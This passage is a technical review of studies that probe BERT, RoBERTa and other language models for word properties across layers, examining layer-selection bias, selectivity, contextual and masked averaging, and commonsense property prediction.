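RoBERTa's scores were similar. Numberbatch, a set of static vectors that also draws on a network of human-supplied facts, scored 0.646.

R² generally rose with depth and then fell, and the later layers predicted most features best. Turton and colleagues see this as consistent with the findings of Jawahar and colleagues, though Jawahar's study did not test lasting properties of words.

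Some features were much easier to predict than others. R² was about 0.8 for Shape but about 0.3 for Slow, and the same features tended to be hard for all the models tested.

### Choosing the best layer after the fact

The second row of the table is biased upwards because Turton and colleagues chose each feature's best layer using the same test results they reported. Each layer's measured R² includes some random error, and picking the highest score favours layers whose error was positive.

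A rough calculation shows the size of the bias. Suppose all 13 layers of BERT-base, counting layer 0, predicted some feature equally well, with a true R² of 0.67. With 535 words, each measured R² would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 13 scores would on average be 1.67 standard deviations too high, or about 0.70 instead of 0.67.

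The errors are not independent, since every layer is tested on the same words and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the expected excess is

0.02 · 1.67 · √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, which is a guess, this comes to 0.011, the same as the whole difference between the two rows for BERT-base. That difference may be slightly too large, because the two figures seem to come from different ways of combining subwords. It is 0.007 using the last piece throughout and 0.010 using the mean. Selection alone could therefore produce the apparent benefit of choosing a layer for each feature, even if every feature had the same best layer. The expected excess is about a fifth larger for BERT-large, which has 25 layers to choose from.

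The first row also involves selection, but the researchers chose one layer by its mean over 65 features. Averaging cancels out much of the chance variation, so the bias should be smaller.

Nested cross-validation would avoid the problem. For each of the 20 tests, the researcher would choose the layer using only the training words, then score that layer on the test words. A feature's score would then reflect any drop in performance from choosing the wrong layer.

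### What 535 words can support

BERT-base's vectors have 768 coordinates and BERT-large's have 1,024, but each probe had only about 508 training words. With more coordinates than words, even a linear probe can normally fit any set of ratings exactly, including shuffled ones. Only a probe's performance on held-out words is therefore evidence that the vectors carry information about the ratings.

That evidence still shows that BERT's vectors carry information about the ratings. Chersoni and colleagues predicted the same features with a regression that first compressed the vectors to 30 components. On held-out words, random vectors gave an explained variance of −0.73, while averaged vectors from BERT-large's top layer gave 0.53. An average R² of 0.67 in Turton and colleagues' experiment is therefore very unlikely to result from overfitting.

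It is less clear what the probes detect. Chersoni and colleagues count 275 of the 535 words as names of concrete objects, and the rest are events, abstract nouns, verbs and adjectives. As an invented example, if the objects averaged 4 on Shape and the other words averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, a probe that could only tell objects from other words would reach an R² of 0.78 without any information about the shape of any object. A feature can therefore be easy to predict because it follows a broad division between words. Slow may be hard to predict because it does not follow such a division. Researchers could check whether a probe detects more than the division between objects and other words by calculating R² among the concrete objects alone.

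The small number of words also makes it hard to compare layers. An early layer might encode a feature in a form that a probe needs thousands of words to learn, while a later layer encodes it in a form that a probe can learn from 508. The later layer would then score higher, though its lead might shrink with more training words. Larger word sets, such as the 9,966 words that Tikhomirova and Wulff used, reduce this problem. Many different sets of weights also fit 508 words equally well, so the weights of any one probe are poor evidence about which coordinates of BERT encode a feature.

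### Do different kinds of feature peak at different layers?

Turton and colleagues also compared how the features' scores changed across the layers of BERT-base. They rescaled each feature's scores to run from 0 at its worst layer to 1 at its best, then used a clustering algorithm to group features with similar profiles. They settled on three clusters, two that peaked in the later layers and one that peaked in the middle layers. One of the two later-peaking clusters had much lower R² than the other.

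The clusters did not match the domains that Binder and colleagues had assigned. Turton and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of features are together in both groupings or apart in both. Identical groupings score 1 and random groupings score 0 on average; these clusters scored 0.02. Three clusters cannot match 14 domains exactly, but three clusters of equal size that kept every domain whole would score about 0.4.

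Some related features fell in the same cluster. One cluster contained Human, Face, Speech and Body, which all concern people, and another contained six of the seven hearing features. But Turton and colleagues noticed these patterns after seeing the clusters, and with 65 features and three clusters, some related features would end up together by chance.

The rescaling makes the profiles harder to trust. It stretches a feature whose R² ranges only from 0.60 to 0.62 across the layers to the same height as one whose R² ranges from 0.40 to 0.70, so the first feature's profile may be mostly noise. Repeating the clustering on two random halves of the 535 words would show which features keep the same profile.

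## How the choice of context shifts the best layer

Turton and colleagues made every word's vector by averaging over 250 sentences, so their results cannot show whether another kind of context would have favoured a different layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff varied both the layer and the context. They predicted 58 word properties from every layer of ten models, including BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and did this for each of three kinds of vector.

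### The words and their ratings

In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) assembled psychNorms, the collection of measures that the study draws on. They screened 3,056 articles for published word ratings, then added measures from an existing database and the 65 features of Binder and colleagues. The collection contains 292 measures in 27 categories.

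Some of these measures cover only 703 words and others nearly 80,000. Tikhomirova and Wulff kept the 58 with the widest coverage and chose 9,966 words that as many of the 58 as possible cover. About half the words are nouns. Requiring wide coverage excludes many specific properties, such as whether a banana is edible. The closest measure is a rating of how strongly people experience it by taste.

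The 58 measures are also weighted towards how people use words. Ten are frequency counts from different corpora, and five more count how many documents contain a word, which is nearly the same thing. Another 14 record how quickly or accurately people respond to a word, for instance when deciding whether a string of letters is a real word. An average over all 58 therefore reflects what words name less than one might expect.

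### Three vectors for each word

For a word w at layer ℓ, the three vectors are:

- isolated: h_ℓ(w, ∅), where the model receives the word with no sentence
- template: h_ℓ(w, "What is the meaning of the word w?")
- averaged: (1/50) · Σ_i h_ℓ(w, c_i), where c_1 to c_50 are random sentences containing w from C4, a large corpus of web text

Pilot tests showed little benefit from more than 50 sentences. If a tokenizer splits the word, its vector is the mean over the pieces.

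The probe is ridge regression, a linear regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus α times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger α keeps the weights smaller. In each run, Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at random and used five-fold cross-validation, with 3,200 training words and 800 test words in each fold. They chose α, between 1,000 and 10,000, using only the training words. Ten runs gave 50 scores for each combination of property, model, layer and kind of vector. They repeated the procedure with shuffled ratings to calculate selectivity.

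### What context adds

These are the scores for the two models, averaged over the 58 properties. The first number is selectivity and the number in brackets is raw R².

| | First layer | Last layer | Best layer | Mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, isolated | 0.57 (0.45) | 0.48 (0.41) | 0.59 (0.47) | 0.54 (0.45) |
| BERT-large, template | 0.58 (0.45) | 0.58 (0.50) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.60 (0.50) |
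| BERT-large, averaged | 0.60 (0.46) | 0.60 (0.53) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.62 (0.51) |
| RoBERTa-large, isolated | 0.32 (0.22) | 0.47 (0.40) | 0.52 (0.43) | 0.48 (0.39) |
| RoBERTa-large, template | 0.61 (0.48) | 0.60 (0.53) | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.63 (0.54) |
| RoBERTa-large, averaged | 0.61 (0.48) | 0.61 (0.54) | 0.67 (0.56) | 0.65 (0.55) |

Across all ten models, context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and the median raw R² by 0.106, and all 58 properties benefited. Averaged vectors usually did slightly better than template vectors.

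Context also reduced the differences between layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that template and averaged vectors keep 80 to 90% of their peak selectivity over large parts of the network, while isolated vectors have sharper and later peaks. BERT and RoBERTa vary even less across layers when vectors are averaged. BERT's worst layer reaches 94% of the selectivity of its best, and RoBERTa's worst reaches 91%, compared with 81% and 62% for isolated vectors. A researcher who averages over sentences therefore loses little selectivity by using a layer other than the best one.

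### A missing space

RoBERTa's isolated vectors are already poor at the first layer, where their selectivity is 0.32, compared with 0.61 for averaged vectors. Lack of context can hardly be the reason, because the first layer here is apparently layer 0, which contains no information from the surrounding words.

The tokenizer is a more likely cause. RoBERTa treats the space before a word as part of the subword, so "banana" at the start of a text and "banana" after another word are different entries in its vocabulary. A word that is a single token after a space may also be split into several without one. BERT's tokenizer ignores spaces, so this cannot happen in BERT.

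The results for the other models fit this explanation. At the first layer, averaged vectors beat isolated ones by only 0.01 to 0.03 in BERT and three other encoders, which read text in both directions. In RoBERTa and the five decoders, which read from left to right, the gap is 0.12 to 0.29. Tikhomirova and Wulff do not mention putting a space before the isolated word.

In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) tested how adding a space affects seven models that turn whole texts into vectors. In two of them, both with BERT's kind of tokenizer, the space did not change the similarity scores. In a model from the Qwen family, it raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.286 to 0.495, but on WordSim-353 it lowered the score of one OpenAI model from 0.723 to 0.551.

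If this is right, part of the apparent benefit of context comes from feeding the model the usual form of the word. This would also explain some of the late peaks of isolated vectors. Garí Soler and colleagues found that split words start badly and improve faster with depth, and a word without its leading space may do the same. BERT does not have this problem, and the selectivity of its isolated vectors falls from 0.57 at the first layer to 0.48 at the last. The simplest test would be to run the isolated condition again with a space in front of every word.

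### One question in place of fifty sentences

Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the template may be good enough for large studies. Averaging over contexts for their 9,966 words requires a corpus and almost 500,000 sentences per model, while the template requires one short question per word. At the best layer, the template's raw R² is lower than the average's by 0.02 in BERT and 0.01 in RoBERTa. In DeBERTa and Gemma 3, the template's best layer has a slightly higher raw R² than the average's, but lower selectivity.

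The template has another advantage, which they do not discuss. An average over real sentences can pick up information about a word from the words around it, such as how often verbs of eating appear near "banana". The template uses the same question for every word, so any difference between the template vectors of "banana" and "brick" must come from the word and the model. If BERT reaches 0.52 with the template and 0.54 with 50 sentences, the sentences contributed little that the model could not supply itself, on average over these 58 properties. A few properties could still depend heavily on the sentences.

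The template also bears on why later layers often predict lasting properties better than early ones. With template vectors, BERT's raw R² rises from 0.45 at the first layer to 0.50 at the last, and RoBERTa's rises from 0.48 to 0.53. No informative sentence is there to help, so this part of the rise must come from what the models do with the word itself. (Some of it also reflects less overfitting in the last layer.)

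Ranjan compared four short prompts, including "meaning:" followed by the word, and found that the best one differed between models and tests. For one OpenAI model, the "meaning:" prompt raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.502 to 0.671, while a leading space alone raised it only to 0.523. Ranjan proposed such prompts as a substitute for averaging that needs less computation, but did not compare the two methods. *From Associations to Activations* adopts both the question prompt and the 50-sentence average from Tikhomirova and Wulff, and adds two prompts taken from the word-association tasks that its eight decoders performed.

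### Locating a property in depth

When several layers score almost the same, small errors can decide which one comes first. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also calculated a centre of mass, an average position weighted by how well each layer does:

COM = Σ_ℓ (ℓ/L) · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

L is the number of layers, and Δ_ℓ is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the selectivity at the worst layer. A value near 0 means that the property is easiest to read near the input, and a value near 1 that it is easiest to read near the output. Here is an invented model with four layers:

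| Layer | Position | Frequency | Δ | Valence | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

For valence, the weighted positions add up to 0.03 + 0.075 + 0.08 = 0.185. Dividing by the sum of the Δ column, 0.24, gives a centre of mass of 0.77. The centre of mass for frequency is 0.39.

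The measure uses every layer but doesn't reflect how large the differences between layers are. If the valence scores were 0.600, 0.606, 0.610 and 0.608, the centre of mass would still be 0.77, although the choice between those layers would hardly matter. Turton and colleagues' rescaled profiles had the same weakness.

With averaged vectors, the 17 categories of property run from early to late layers in this order, on average over the ten models: frequency, semantic diversity (how varied a word's contexts are), semantic neighbourhood (how close a word is to others in meaning), age of acquisition, three kinds of word-recognition measure, familiarity, concreteness, social relevance, iconicity (whether a word sounds like what it means), bodily action, arousal, sensory experience, valence, dominance and semantic decision (how fast and accurately people judge whether a word is concrete or abstract).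 Among single properties, ratings of taste and smell come almost at the end.

Tikhomirova and Wulff describe this as a progression from lexical to semantic properties, but acknowledge that correlations among many of the properties could produce some of the order. For example, people recognise common words faster, so recognition time partly reflects frequency. If frequency is easiest to read from early layers and meaning from later ones, a measure that reflects both should fall in between, as the recognition measures do. Their position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that BERT handles them at a separate stage.

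The order also depends on the context. With isolated vectors, concreteness rises from ninth to fourth, while familiarity drops from eighth to sixteenth. Frequency stays first and semantic decision stays last in all three conditions.

### What subtracting the shuffled score does

All these positions depend on selectivity, which rises when a probe overfits the shuffled ratings. For instance, a shuffled R² of −0.14 adds 0.14 to a layer's selectivity.

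In the encoders, the shuffled R² differs systematically between early and late layers, as the table shows for averaged vectors. The shuffled column is the raw R² minus the selectivity.

| | Raw R² | Shuffled R² | Selectivity | Error-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first layer | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, first layer | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
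| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, first layer | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, last layer | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The last layer of each model has a clearly higher raw R² than the first. The two layers have equal selectivity in BERT and RoBERTa, and the last layer has lower selectivity in DeBERTa. The first layers compare better on selectivity because their probes overfit about twice as much as the last layers' probes.

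Subtracting the full shuffled score probably overcorrects. A regression on shuffled ratings can overfit all the variation in them, but a regression on real ratings can overfit only the part that the vectors do not predict, which is roughly half. Dividing one prediction error by the other takes this into account:

1 − (1 − R²_real) / (1 − R²_shuffled)

On the error-ratio score in the last column, the last layer is ahead by about 0.03 in BERT and RoBERTa and by 0.01 in DeBERTa. These figures are rough because they come from applying the formula to averages over 58 properties, but they suggest that the true difference lies between those given by the two published measures.

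Selectivity can also make a property that is equally easy to read at every layer look like an early one. Suppose a probe has a raw R² of 0.60 at all four layers of the invented model, while the shuffled R² rises from −0.14 to −0.12, −0.09 and −0.07 across the layers. Selectivity then falls from 0.74 to 0.67, and the centre of mass is 0.41, almost the same as for frequency in the earlier table.

Frequency itself passes this check. When Tikhomirova and Wulff weighted the layers by raw R² instead, frequency and semantic diversity still came first and valence, dominance and semantic decision still came last, but the categories in the middle changed order.

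### The scale of the vectors

How much a ridge regression overfits depends partly on how large the numbers in the vectors are. Let v be the variance of the vectors along some direction and n the number of training words. Ridge regression gives that direction a fraction

s = nv / (nv + α)

of the weight it would get without a penalty, and with shuffled ratings the expected R² is roughly −(1/n) · Σ s², summed over uncorrelated directions. Take 3,200 training words, 1,024 uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1, and a penalty of 10,000. Then s is 0.24 and the shuffled R² is about −0.02. Now multiply every vector by 3.2. The vectors contain exactly the same information, but s rises to 0.77 and the shuffled R² drops to about −0.19.

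Standardising the vectors before the regression would put all layers on the same scale, but Tikhomirova and Wulff describe no such step. Choosing the penalty α separately each time helps, because a larger α offsets longer vectors, but a tenfold range of α can offset only a 3.2-fold difference in length. In an earlier study that probed other kinds of word vector, Hussain, Wulff and colleagues let α vary from 0.00001 to 100,000.

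The penalty can also affect the raw R². Without standardisation, it shrinks the contribution of coordinates with small values the most and barely affects the outlier dimensions. If a layer encodes valence in many small coordinates, a minimum penalty of 1,000 could hide some of that information. Rerunning the analysis with standardised vectors and a wider range of penalties would show how much of the difference between layers remains.

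### Is the last layer really a poor choice?

Tikhomirova and Wulff report that the last layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model, and they warn against the common habit of using it by default. The evidence is strong for decoders, where the last fifth of the network contained 0.86% of the best layers by selectivity and 0.52% by raw R², compared with the 20% expected if best layers were spread evenly.

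In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by raw R². An even share would be 20%, so late layers look like a good place to search only when raw R² is the measure. With averaged vectors, using the last layer instead of the best one lowers raw R² by 0.01 for BERT and 0.02 for RoBERTa, and lowers selectivity by 0.04 and 0.06, respectively.

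Tikhomirova and Wulff stress that even a real drop at the last layer would show only that the information had become harder for a linear probe to recover, not that it was gone.

### Do the models share one order?

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared models by correlating the centres of mass of the 58 properties in one model with those in another. BERT and RoBERTa agree closely when the vectors are averaged, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For isolated vectors the correlation is 0.47, so a study of isolated words could easily conclude that the two models organise word properties differently.

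The claim that all ten models share an order is weaker. With averaged vectors, Tikhomirova and Wulff's matrix gives correlations of 0.23 for DeBERTa and Mistral and 0.24 for DeBERTa and Qwen3, although they write that every pair correlates above 0.30. The correlations also depend heavily on the 16 measures of frequency and semantic diversity, nearly all of which fall at the early end of the order. Without them, DeBERTa's correlations with the five decoders lie between −0.19 and 0.04, while the correlation between BERT and RoBERTa is still 0.85.

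Weighting by raw R² changes the results further. BERT correlates with RoBERTa at 0.77, but with DeBERTa at −0.21 and with the decoder GPT-OSS at −0.40. So the depth order seems reliable for BERT and RoBERTa, at least in English, the only language studied, but doubtful for transformers in general.

### Concreteness from a different vector

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026) shows how far the best layer for a single property can shift in newer models. Ghosh and Jiang prompted four decoders to rate a noun's concreteness from 1 to 5, with or without a sentence containing the noun. They then trained an MLP on the vector of the prompt's last token instead of the noun's own vector, because in a decoder the last token can carry information from everything before it.

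The predictions correlated highly with human ratings even in the earliest layers. The correlation stayed high through the top layer when the input was the word alone, but peaked early and then declined when the word was in a sentence. Ghosh and Jiang attribute this decline to the model taking in the context. In "a window of opportunity", the window is no longer a concrete object, so a prediction from a vector that reflects the sentence should differ from the rating people gave to "window" alone. The probe's score can therefore fall in later layers because the model better represents how the word is used in that sentence.

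When the prompt left out the sentence, the correlation reached 0.98 in all four models, which is suspiciously high. The data included up to 20 sentences for the same noun, and Ghosh and Jiang trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If they split by sentence and not by noun, many test nouns would also have been in the training set. Without the sentence, all prompts for such a noun would be identical, so the MLP could have memorized the rating. That would work at any layer where the last token identifies the noun, and would produce a high, flat curve like the one they found.

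## Averaging with the word hidden from the model

An average of BERT's vectors for "banana" combines what the model has learned about bananas with information from the sampled sentences. Hiding the word from the model removes the former. Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, built type-level vectors this way and found them better than ordinary averages for sorting nouns into kinds, but worse for judging how similar two nouns are.

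### How the masked average works

Li and colleagues took up to 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia for each noun, excluding sentences of more than 64 words. They dropped nouns with fewer than 10 usable sentences. In each sentence, they replaced the noun with BERT's [MASK] token, ran the sentence through BERT-large and kept the final-layer vector at the masked position. They used the mean of these vectors to represent the noun.

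A single blank replaces the whole noun, even one that the tokenizer would split, so there are no subwords to combine. The drawback is that this method takes more computation. As Gupta and Jaggi point out, it needs a separate pass through the model for each hidden word, whereas one pass gives ordinary vectors for every word in a sentence.

BERT predicts the missing word from the final-layer vector at the blank, so its guesses give a rough idea of what the vector contains. Here are three sentences about bananas:

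| Sentence with the word hidden | Some of BERT-large's top ten guesses |
|---|---|
| ___ are cultivated by both small farmers and large land holders | they, crops, potatoes, vegetables, trees |
| Banoffee pie is an English dessert (…) made from ___, cream and toffee | cheese, butter, eggs, chocolate, honey |
| ___ are a popular fruit consumed worldwide (and so on) | they, bananas, citrus, apples, grapes |

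BERT predicts a crop for the hidden word in the first sentence, an ingredient in the second and a fruit in the third. It predicts "bananas" only in the third.

The link between vectors and guesses also helps to interpret the average. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, write the probability of word x at the blank in context c as

p(x | c) = exp(e_x · h(c)) / Σ_y exp(e_y · h(c))

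where h(c) is the final-layer vector at the blank and e_x is the embedding of x. Taking logarithms and averaging over n sentences gives

e_x · h̄ = (1/n) · Σ_i log p(x | c_i) + constant

The constant is the same for every x, so the masked average ranks all the words in the vocabulary by how well they fit the noun's contexts on average. "Potatoes" fits the farming sentence but not the dessert, which lowers its rank. Two nouns get similar masked averages if the same words could replace them. (This is only approximate, because BERT transforms the vector slightly before comparing it with the embeddings.)

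### Removing idiosyncratic sentences

Some sentences say little about what a noun has in common with others. One of Li and colleagues' examples is about the "banana equivalent dose", an informal measure of radiation exposure. They filtered out such sentences as follows:

1. Pool the masked vectors of all the nouns.
2. For each vector, find its k nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine.
3. If all k neighbours belong to the same noun as the vector itself, discard the vector.
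4. Average the noun's remaining vectors.

They chose k, between 3 and 100, on separate tuning data. The idea behind the filter is that a context found only with bananas expresses something that is true only of bananas. The filter removed, for example, a sentence about statistics that distinguish bananas from plantains, one about a recording of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" and one about the Big Pineapple, a tourist attraction. It also removed a sentence that contained "salamander" twice, so hiding one occurrence left the other visible.

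The filter does not work if the word is visible, because unmasked vectors cluster by word. The nearest neighbours of a "banana" vector are usually other "banana" vectors, even when the sentence is ordinary. On the X-McRae set of nouns, the filter removed 83.1% of the unmasked vectors but only 39.7% of the masked ones. Voita and colleagues found that information about the input word recovered in the top layers of a small masked-word model, which may explain why words still cluster so tightly at the end of the network.

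### Masked and unmasked scores on word classes

Li and colleagues tested the vectors on five datasets. X-McRae and CSLB, both based on feature norms, cover commonsense properties such as being dangerous or made of metal. Morrow has everyday categories such as fruits and furniture, WordNet supersenses are broad classes such as person and plant, and BabelNet domains are topics such as music. For each class, they trained a linear classifier and used it to rank the test nouns.

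The score is mean average precision, which is the average precision for each class, averaged over all classes and given as a percentage. For example, if a class has two members among the test nouns and the classifier ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision for that class is 0.83.

| Dataset | Nouns | Unmasked, last layer | Unmasked, chosen layer | Masked | Masked and filtered |
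|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-McRae | 513 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CSLB | 635 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 64.4 |
| Morrow | 888 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| WordNet supersenses | 18,200 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| BabelNet domains | 12,477 | 38.7 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 57.9 |

(They chose the layer in the fourth column on tuning data.)

Masking adds about 20 points on WordNet and BabelNet but only 1.7 on X-McRae. It lowers the score on CSLB. Without the filter, masked vectors also do worse than a well-chosen unmasked layer on CSLB and Morrow. Applying the filter to unmasked vectors cuts the X-McRae score from 70.8 to 45.0.

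The large gains may partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose negative examples. X-McRae comes with real ones, but for the other four datasets they trained each classifier against random nouns from BERT's vocabulary, which the tokenizer presumably keeps whole. That vocabulary has only 30,000 entries of all kinds, so BERT must split many of the 18,200 WordNet nouns. A classifier for animals could therefore do well in training by telling split words from whole ones. This wouldn't help on the test, where the negative examples are nouns from other classes. Masking prevents this shortcut because it replaces every noun with a single blank. The everyday nouns in CSLB and Morrow are probably split less often, which would fit the smaller gains there.

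Wang, Bouraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection*, found no such gap. They used a different classifier and reported F1. Li and colleagues' F1 scores on BabelNet were 52.1 masked and 38.8 unmasked. With BERT-large and random sentences, Wang and colleagues got 38.7 masked and 39.6 unmasked. When they spread each word's sentences over several topics, the scores on WordNet supersenses were 60.6 masked and 60.3 unmasked. Spreading the sentences mattered more than hiding the word, raising the masked score on the McRae properties from 52.0 to 63.0.

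Masking did help in a later study, *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Li and Bouraoui, 2023), which took its negative examples from the same word lists. Masking raised F1 from 67.2 to 78.6 on 56 fine-grained categories, such as weapons and units of time, and from 62.5 to 79.3 on another set of 21 classes. Li and Bouraoui attribute these scores to BERT-large, but most of the comparable scores in the same table match the earlier study's figures for RoBERTa-large, so it is unclear which model produced them. Masking therefore probably makes categories easier to find, but the size of the gain on WordNet is doubtful.

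### The reversal on word similarity

Masking lowered the scores on similarity tests. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. All three tests use only nouns, so the SimLex scores are not comparable with scores on the full SimLex set.

| BERT-large vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim | SemEval-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, last layer | 58.7 | 70.9 | 66.5 |
| Unmasked, average of layers | 57.8 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
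| Masked | 41.0 | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| Masked and filtered | 42.6 | 67.6 | 64.0 |

Hiding the word from the model changes the nearest neighbours of "austrian". When the word is visible, they include "austria", "vienna", "archduke" and "innsbruck", which all relate to Austria. When it is hidden, they are "slovak", "czech", "dutch" and "hungarian", which could all replace "austrian" in a sentence about a composer or a government.

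Words that can replace each other need not be similar in meaning. "Winter" and "summer" fit many of the same sentences, as do "absence" and "presence" or "dog" and "cat". All three pairs ranked in the most similar quarter by masked vectors but in the least similar quarter by SimLex ratings, for which raters were told to give opposites low scores. The reverse happened with "violin" and "instrument", probably because a word for a category and a word for one of its members appear in different contexts. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in a plot of BERT-base vectors, where "turnip" and "peach" formed separate groups when the words were visible to the model but grouped together when they were hidden.

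Li and colleagues compared the vectors by plain cosine, which may explain some of the drop. Li and Bouraoui found that even random pairs of masked averages had high cosine similarity.

### Does masking separate the word from its contexts?

Li and Bouraoui write that a masked vector reflects the sentence "rather than any prior knowledge about the concept". If so, the masked score would measure what the contexts supply, and the unmasked score minus the masked score would measure what the information BERT stores about the word adds.

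For the results above, that subtraction gives −1.7 points for X-McRae and −20.9 for WordNet. These can't be amounts of knowledge, because they are negative, and a sentence containing "banana" has all the information in its masked version, plus the word itself. If the unmasked vectors score lower, the reason must be how BERT processes the sentence or how easily the classifier can extract the information from the vectors.

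One likely reason is that BERT is trained mostly to fill in blanks. Blanks to fill make up 12% of all training positions, and unaltered words to predict make up only 1.5%, so the final-layer vector of a visible word gets little direct training. Vectors for blanks also seem to occupy parts of the vector space that vectors for ordinary words do not. Meng and colleagues ran 5 million tokens through RoBERTa-base and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in its vectors. In nearly every layer, the number was higher when some words were masked, and the difference was largest in the deeper layers. A masked and an unmasked average can therefore differ in geometry even where they hold the same information about a word.

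A masked average reflects the contexts as interpreted by a model that has already learned a good deal about the hidden word. BERT uses the same embeddings to read words and to predict them. Those embeddings alone, with no sentence, scored 69.1 on X-McRae in Li and colleagues' test, close to the 72.5 of masked averages. To give "bananas" a high probability, the vector at the blank has to line up with the embedding of "bananas", so it picks up some of what that embedding encodes about bananas. Guesses such as "apples" and "citrus" add information about other fruit in the same way.

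It is hard to tell how much this interpretation adds. Skip-gram, a version of word2vec that learns only from neighbouring words, scored 57.7 on X-McRae, well below the masked average. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on nearly the same data, skip-gram scored higher than BERT-large's masked average, 59.6 to 52.0.

If a classifier can predict edibility from masked averages, the contexts and BERT's general knowledge are enough to predict it, so success with ordinary averages is weak evidence that BERT has stored the fact with the word. If unmasked vectors do much better than masked ones, as on SimLex, the visible word probably contributes something. But a lower unmasked score does not show that BERT lacks knowledge of the word.

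A fairer comparison would take both vectors from a blank in the final layer. One would come from the prompt "banana means ___", which shows the word without informative context, and the other from a masked Wikipedia sentence, which gives the context but hides the word. The special geometry of blanks would then affect both vectors about equally. Leaving out sentences in which BERT correctly guesses the hidden word would also show how much the masked average depends on recognising it.

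### Vectors tuned for properties

*Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke, 2022) uses that prompt but fine-tunes BERT instead of leaving it frozen. One copy of BERT encodes the noun and another encodes a property, and training makes the dot product of the two vectors large when the noun has the property.

Their more important result for probing concerns how to test such vectors. X-McRae's standard test uses new nouns but the same properties as in training. To predict that peaches are eaten in summer, a model only has to find that "peach" resembles "apple", "banana", "orange" and "pear", which have that label in the training data. Simply copying the labels of the most similar training noun, with skip-gram vectors, gave an F1 of 70.8, above an estimate of 67 for people. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke therefore also tested properties that were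 not in the training data:

| New in the test | BERT-base | BERT-base with extra training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 77.7 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| Properties | 30.7 | 49.6 | 26.5 |
| Both | 25.2 | 44.5 | 26.0 |

The extra training used about 200,000 pairs of nouns with their categories or properties. Without it, BERT did no better than chance when both the noun and the property were new.

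This makes Li and colleagues' X-McRae scores harder to interpret, because masked averages are good at grouping things of the same kind. The averages may predict that a peach is eaten in summer only because they group it with other fruits. The same doubt applies to any probe trained separately for each property, whichever layer its vectors come from.

To make masked vectors reflect properties more directly, Li and Bouraoui trained BERT to give similar vectors to sentences that express the same property, even when the sentences are about different things. For example, one sentence might be about submarines hiding under water and the other about sharks living in underwater canyons. One version found such pairs by checking whether the two sentences' vectors had neighbours from the same nouns. With filtering, this version raised F1 on X-McRae from 64.1 to 71.9. Another version found pairs with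 ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and reached 73.7, so most of the gain did not depend on outside facts about the nouns.

They also tried a small network that read a noun's sentence vectors one by one and kept the highest value of each feature it computed. On CSLB, this raised the F1 of the ConceptNet version from 59.4 to 71.8. The improvement was largest for properties such as "is furry" and "grows on plants". If only 10 of 500 sentences imply that an animal is furry, averaging dilutes that evidence fiftyfold, while taking the maximum can preserve it.

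Even tuned vectors mostly group things by category. Kteich, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings* that the usual vector for "banana" is close to those of other fruits but not to those of other yellow things. They trained a BERT model to weight the coordinates differently for different aspects, such as colour or location. One test was to find, among ten nouns, the three that shared a property but came from different categories. Their method found all three edible things 26% of the time with one vector per noun, and 67% of the time with ten differently weighted versions of each vector. For dangerous things, the figures were only 3% and 13%.

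### Words and contexts in newer models

Recent work has largely moved away from averaging over a corpus. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, prompt models such as Llama 3 with the name of a thing and use the vector of the last token. To estimate how sweet a banana is, they compare its vector with the vector for "a very sweet food". Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did poorly, averaging 53.5 over six aspects of taste. Training it on other properties raised the average to 72.6.

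They note that text often leaves out what people can see or taste and cite a finding that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". A masked average is especially vulnerable to this problem because the contexts are its main evidence about the hidden word.

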